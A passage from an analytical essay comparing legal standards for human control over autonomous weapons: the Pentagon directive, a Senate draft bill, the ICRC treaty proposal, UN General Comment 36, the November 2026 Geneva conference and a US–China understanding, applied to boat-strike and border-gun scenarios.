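A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class of targets. A drone sent after three boats that an analyst has picked out is semi-autonomous, while one sent after any small fast boat in a zone is autonomous and needs the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review only if they have no autonomous mode. A gun like the Super aEgis II, which can fire manually or by itself, would need the review even if its owners planned to use only the manual mode. This is sensible because anyone with access to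 the settings could change the mode.

Officials must review a weapon again if its software, mission, surroundings or targets become substantially different from those they approved. SOUTHCOM would therefore need a new review before using an autonomous weapon approved for destroying enemy radars against suspected smugglers. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Some members of Congress may therefore know more about these weapons than the public does.

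The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not have covered the self-firing devices on the East German fence. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire. It binds only organisations within the Defense Department. The border police and the Coast Guard normally come under the Department of Homeland Security, so neither would need the Pentagon's approval for an automatic gun.

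### The Senate's draft defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase more specific. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that enables manual control;
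- give operators adequate data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could not abolish it by signing a new directive. It would set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

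The targeting records would help investigators most, because they might show why a weapon attacked one boat and not another. A weapon can meet the requirement to "allow" supervision even if its supervisor has no time to look at most of its targets, and the provisions that Arms Control Today describes do not require a person to approve each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon office that would check whether the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

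These provisions appear not to be law yet. They largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. But the committee's draft has no legal force until both houses pass the same text and the president signs it. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. At the end of November, the Pentagon team setting up such a command was still planning for the possibility that Congress would pass no legislation on it, which suggests the bill was unfinished.

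### The Red Cross position

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. States would restrict the rest, for example to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. They would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operate, and require a supervisor who can intervene in time.

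Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC argues, in its position paper of March 2026, that the attack legally begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person must judge it. The user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. This is feasible only if the target's legal status is likely to stay the same. A warship is always a military target, but a fishing boat becomes one only if someone uses it for a military purpose, or intends to, and a soldier gains protection as soon as he surrenders.

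Schmitt would allow a weapon to attack people if it could reliably tell fighters from civilians, whereas the ICRC considers such use "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the law. The ICRC's legal argument is convincing for a long patrol among civilians, but less so for a weapon that operates for one minute over a trench from which soldiers are firing, since little can change in that time. The case for a ban then depends more on the ICRC's ethical objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill.

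The ban would leave out much of the technology in current use. The ICRC does not classify a missile as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has chosen, and its paper does not cover decision-support systems. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty with the same two bans, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

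### General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons in General Comment No. 36, adopted in 2018, which applies in both peace and war. The Committee was concerned that such weapons lack human compassion and judgment, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible for their use. It would accept them only if a state first establishes that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

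The comment does not expressly require a person to approve each attack, but few autonomous weapons could meet its ordinary limits on lethal force outside armed conflict.

The comment also says that states must investigate killings that may have been unlawful, and that the investigation must be independent, prompt and thorough. In armed conflict, states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, the legal basis for particular attacks and how they identify targets. The US government has not fully disclosed any of these for the boat strikes. General comments are not binding in themselves, and the United States does not accept that the Covenant applies to its actions abroad.

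### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. An expert group in Geneva worked on a draft with two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for instance because nobody can direct them at a specific military target. The second would limit the targets, area and time of use for all other autonomous weapons, and require human judgment and control. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure, but its ban is much wider because it also covers weapons that target people, even accurate ones.

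The Convention's 128 members held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026, and most participants wanted to begin negotiating a binding protocol. Partway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiations. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the main proposal would have produced a protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted one within a year. The majority argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

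The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right that the laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks whatever the weapon. But lawyers who accept those laws still disagree about whether a machine may choose human targets, as Schmitt and the ICRC do. A treaty could settle this question. Governments can agree on voluntary norms more quickly than on a treaty. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the US State Department issued in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. But no state can hold another legally responsible for ignoring such norms.

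Members of the Convention decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Løvold describes how the majority gave way. By Thursday evening, some states had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30.

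The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The words "prohibitions and restrictions" summed up the two-part approach. The experts can still propose bans but have no instruction to include any.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a foreign ministry statement that *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* quotes (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The group's previous mandate covered only the "elements of an instrument", and it may now write a whole one. This progress is real but modest, because Russia or the United States can still block the final text.

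Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. States did this in the 1990s, when they negotiated the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons.

### Policing and borders outside war

Even a strong protocol from Geneva would probably not protect a migrant at a border fence in peacetime. The Convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not to riots or isolated acts of violence. The ICRC's position paper also does not cover law enforcement or the limits human rights law imposes. A state could therefore accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target enemy soldiers and still install such weapons to shoot civilians at its border.

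Human rights law would forbid nearly all of those shots, but courts usually apply it after someone has died. A ban on the weapon would make the gun illegal before it fired. States can write a treaty to cover peacetime. Members of the mine treaty promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which includes at a border in peacetime. States that negotiated outside the Convention could make the same promise about autonomous weapons that target people.

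If the United States joined a Geneva protocol, the protocol would apply to the boat strikes only if they were part of an armed conflict, which is disputed. The government could not consistently claim to be at war with the smugglers while denying that the protocol covered autonomous weapons it used against them.

### The US–China understanding

During the Geneva conference, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment, one that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and another that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

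The second version is much weaker, because an attack on one boat with four people aboard might not count as major, and a person who launches a drone is arguably involved in everything it does afterwards. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). These measures could help if one country's drone attacked the other's forces by mistake, but they would not affect how either country uses machines against smugglers or migrants.

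### Three cases

The table leaves out the Geneva instrument, because states have not written it yet.

| Standard | Approval of each attack | Limits on target, area and time | Ability to intervene | Senior review | Investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not required | Time and area must match what the commander intended | Operators can switch functions off; power to stop each attack is optional | Twice, with exemptions and a waiver | Left to other Pentagon rules |
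| Senate draft | Not required | Must comply with law and military policy | Required | Would write the directive's review into law | Targeting records; repository of failures and near misses |
| ICRC proposal | A person must choose any human target | Objects that are military by nature, no civilians present, limited area and time | Required, and in time to matter | Legal review under existing law | Left to existing law |
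| General Comment 36 | Not expressly required | Use must respect the right to life | Not specified | State must assess the weapon first | Independent investigation |
| US–China understanding | A person must be "involved", at least in major actions | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Suppose first that a US officer examines a suspected drug boat on a screen and approves an attack, and a drone crew guides a missile onto the boat by laser. Nobody aboard is threatening anyone. The directive does not cover the missile, because an operator guides it. If the missile instead homed in by itself on the boat the officer had chosen, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The ICRC's bans would not apply, and a person would clearly be involved, as the US–China understanding requires.

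The strike therefore satisfies or falls outside every rule on human control. It is still unlawful unless there is an armed conflict and the people aboard are lawful targets in it. The relevant part of General Comment 36 is its general limit on killing, which applies whether or not a machine is involved.

The second case is an unsupervised gun on a border tower that fires by itself at anyone who climbs the fence. In peacetime, it kills a migrant who is climbing. If the army owned the gun, senior officials would have had to review it twice because it selects people as targets. They could in theory have approved it, though the lawyers who checked it should have objected. If the border police owned it, neither the directive nor the Senate's provisions would apply. Under General Comment 36, the state could not justify the gun, because shooting unarmed climbers violates the right to life.

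The third case is the fleet of 20 armed craft whose supervisor can only veto attacks. In the earlier example, 28 attacks an hour went ahead without review, and seven of those were unlawful. The fleet would need senior review if it was meant to attack boats with people aboard, unless the Pentagon argued that the craft were defending themselves against materiel. Before the fleet entered service, the reviewers would have to verify that operators could exercise appropriate levels of judgment. They could count how many requests the supervisor examined in an exercise, but the directive does not specify how many would be enough.

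The fleet might well meet the Senate committee's requirements too, since the supervisor has a veto and plenty of data on screen. Anyone checking the targeting records later could count the attacks that nobody had reviewed. Under the ICRC's proposal, the fleet would be illegal if it targeted people. Even if its owners claimed that it targeted only boats, it would not meet the proposal's requirements, because small civilian boats are not military by nature and the supervisor cannot intervene in time. The state could not justify the fleet under General Comment 36 either, because it makes seven unlawful attacks an hour.

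None of the standards in the table limits how many craft one person may supervise or requires requests to be cancelled if nobody has examined them. The military could set separate limits for missile defence and for smuggling patrols, since, as US officials rightly say, one limit would not suit both. An officer assigned too many craft could then show that her commander had broken the limit.
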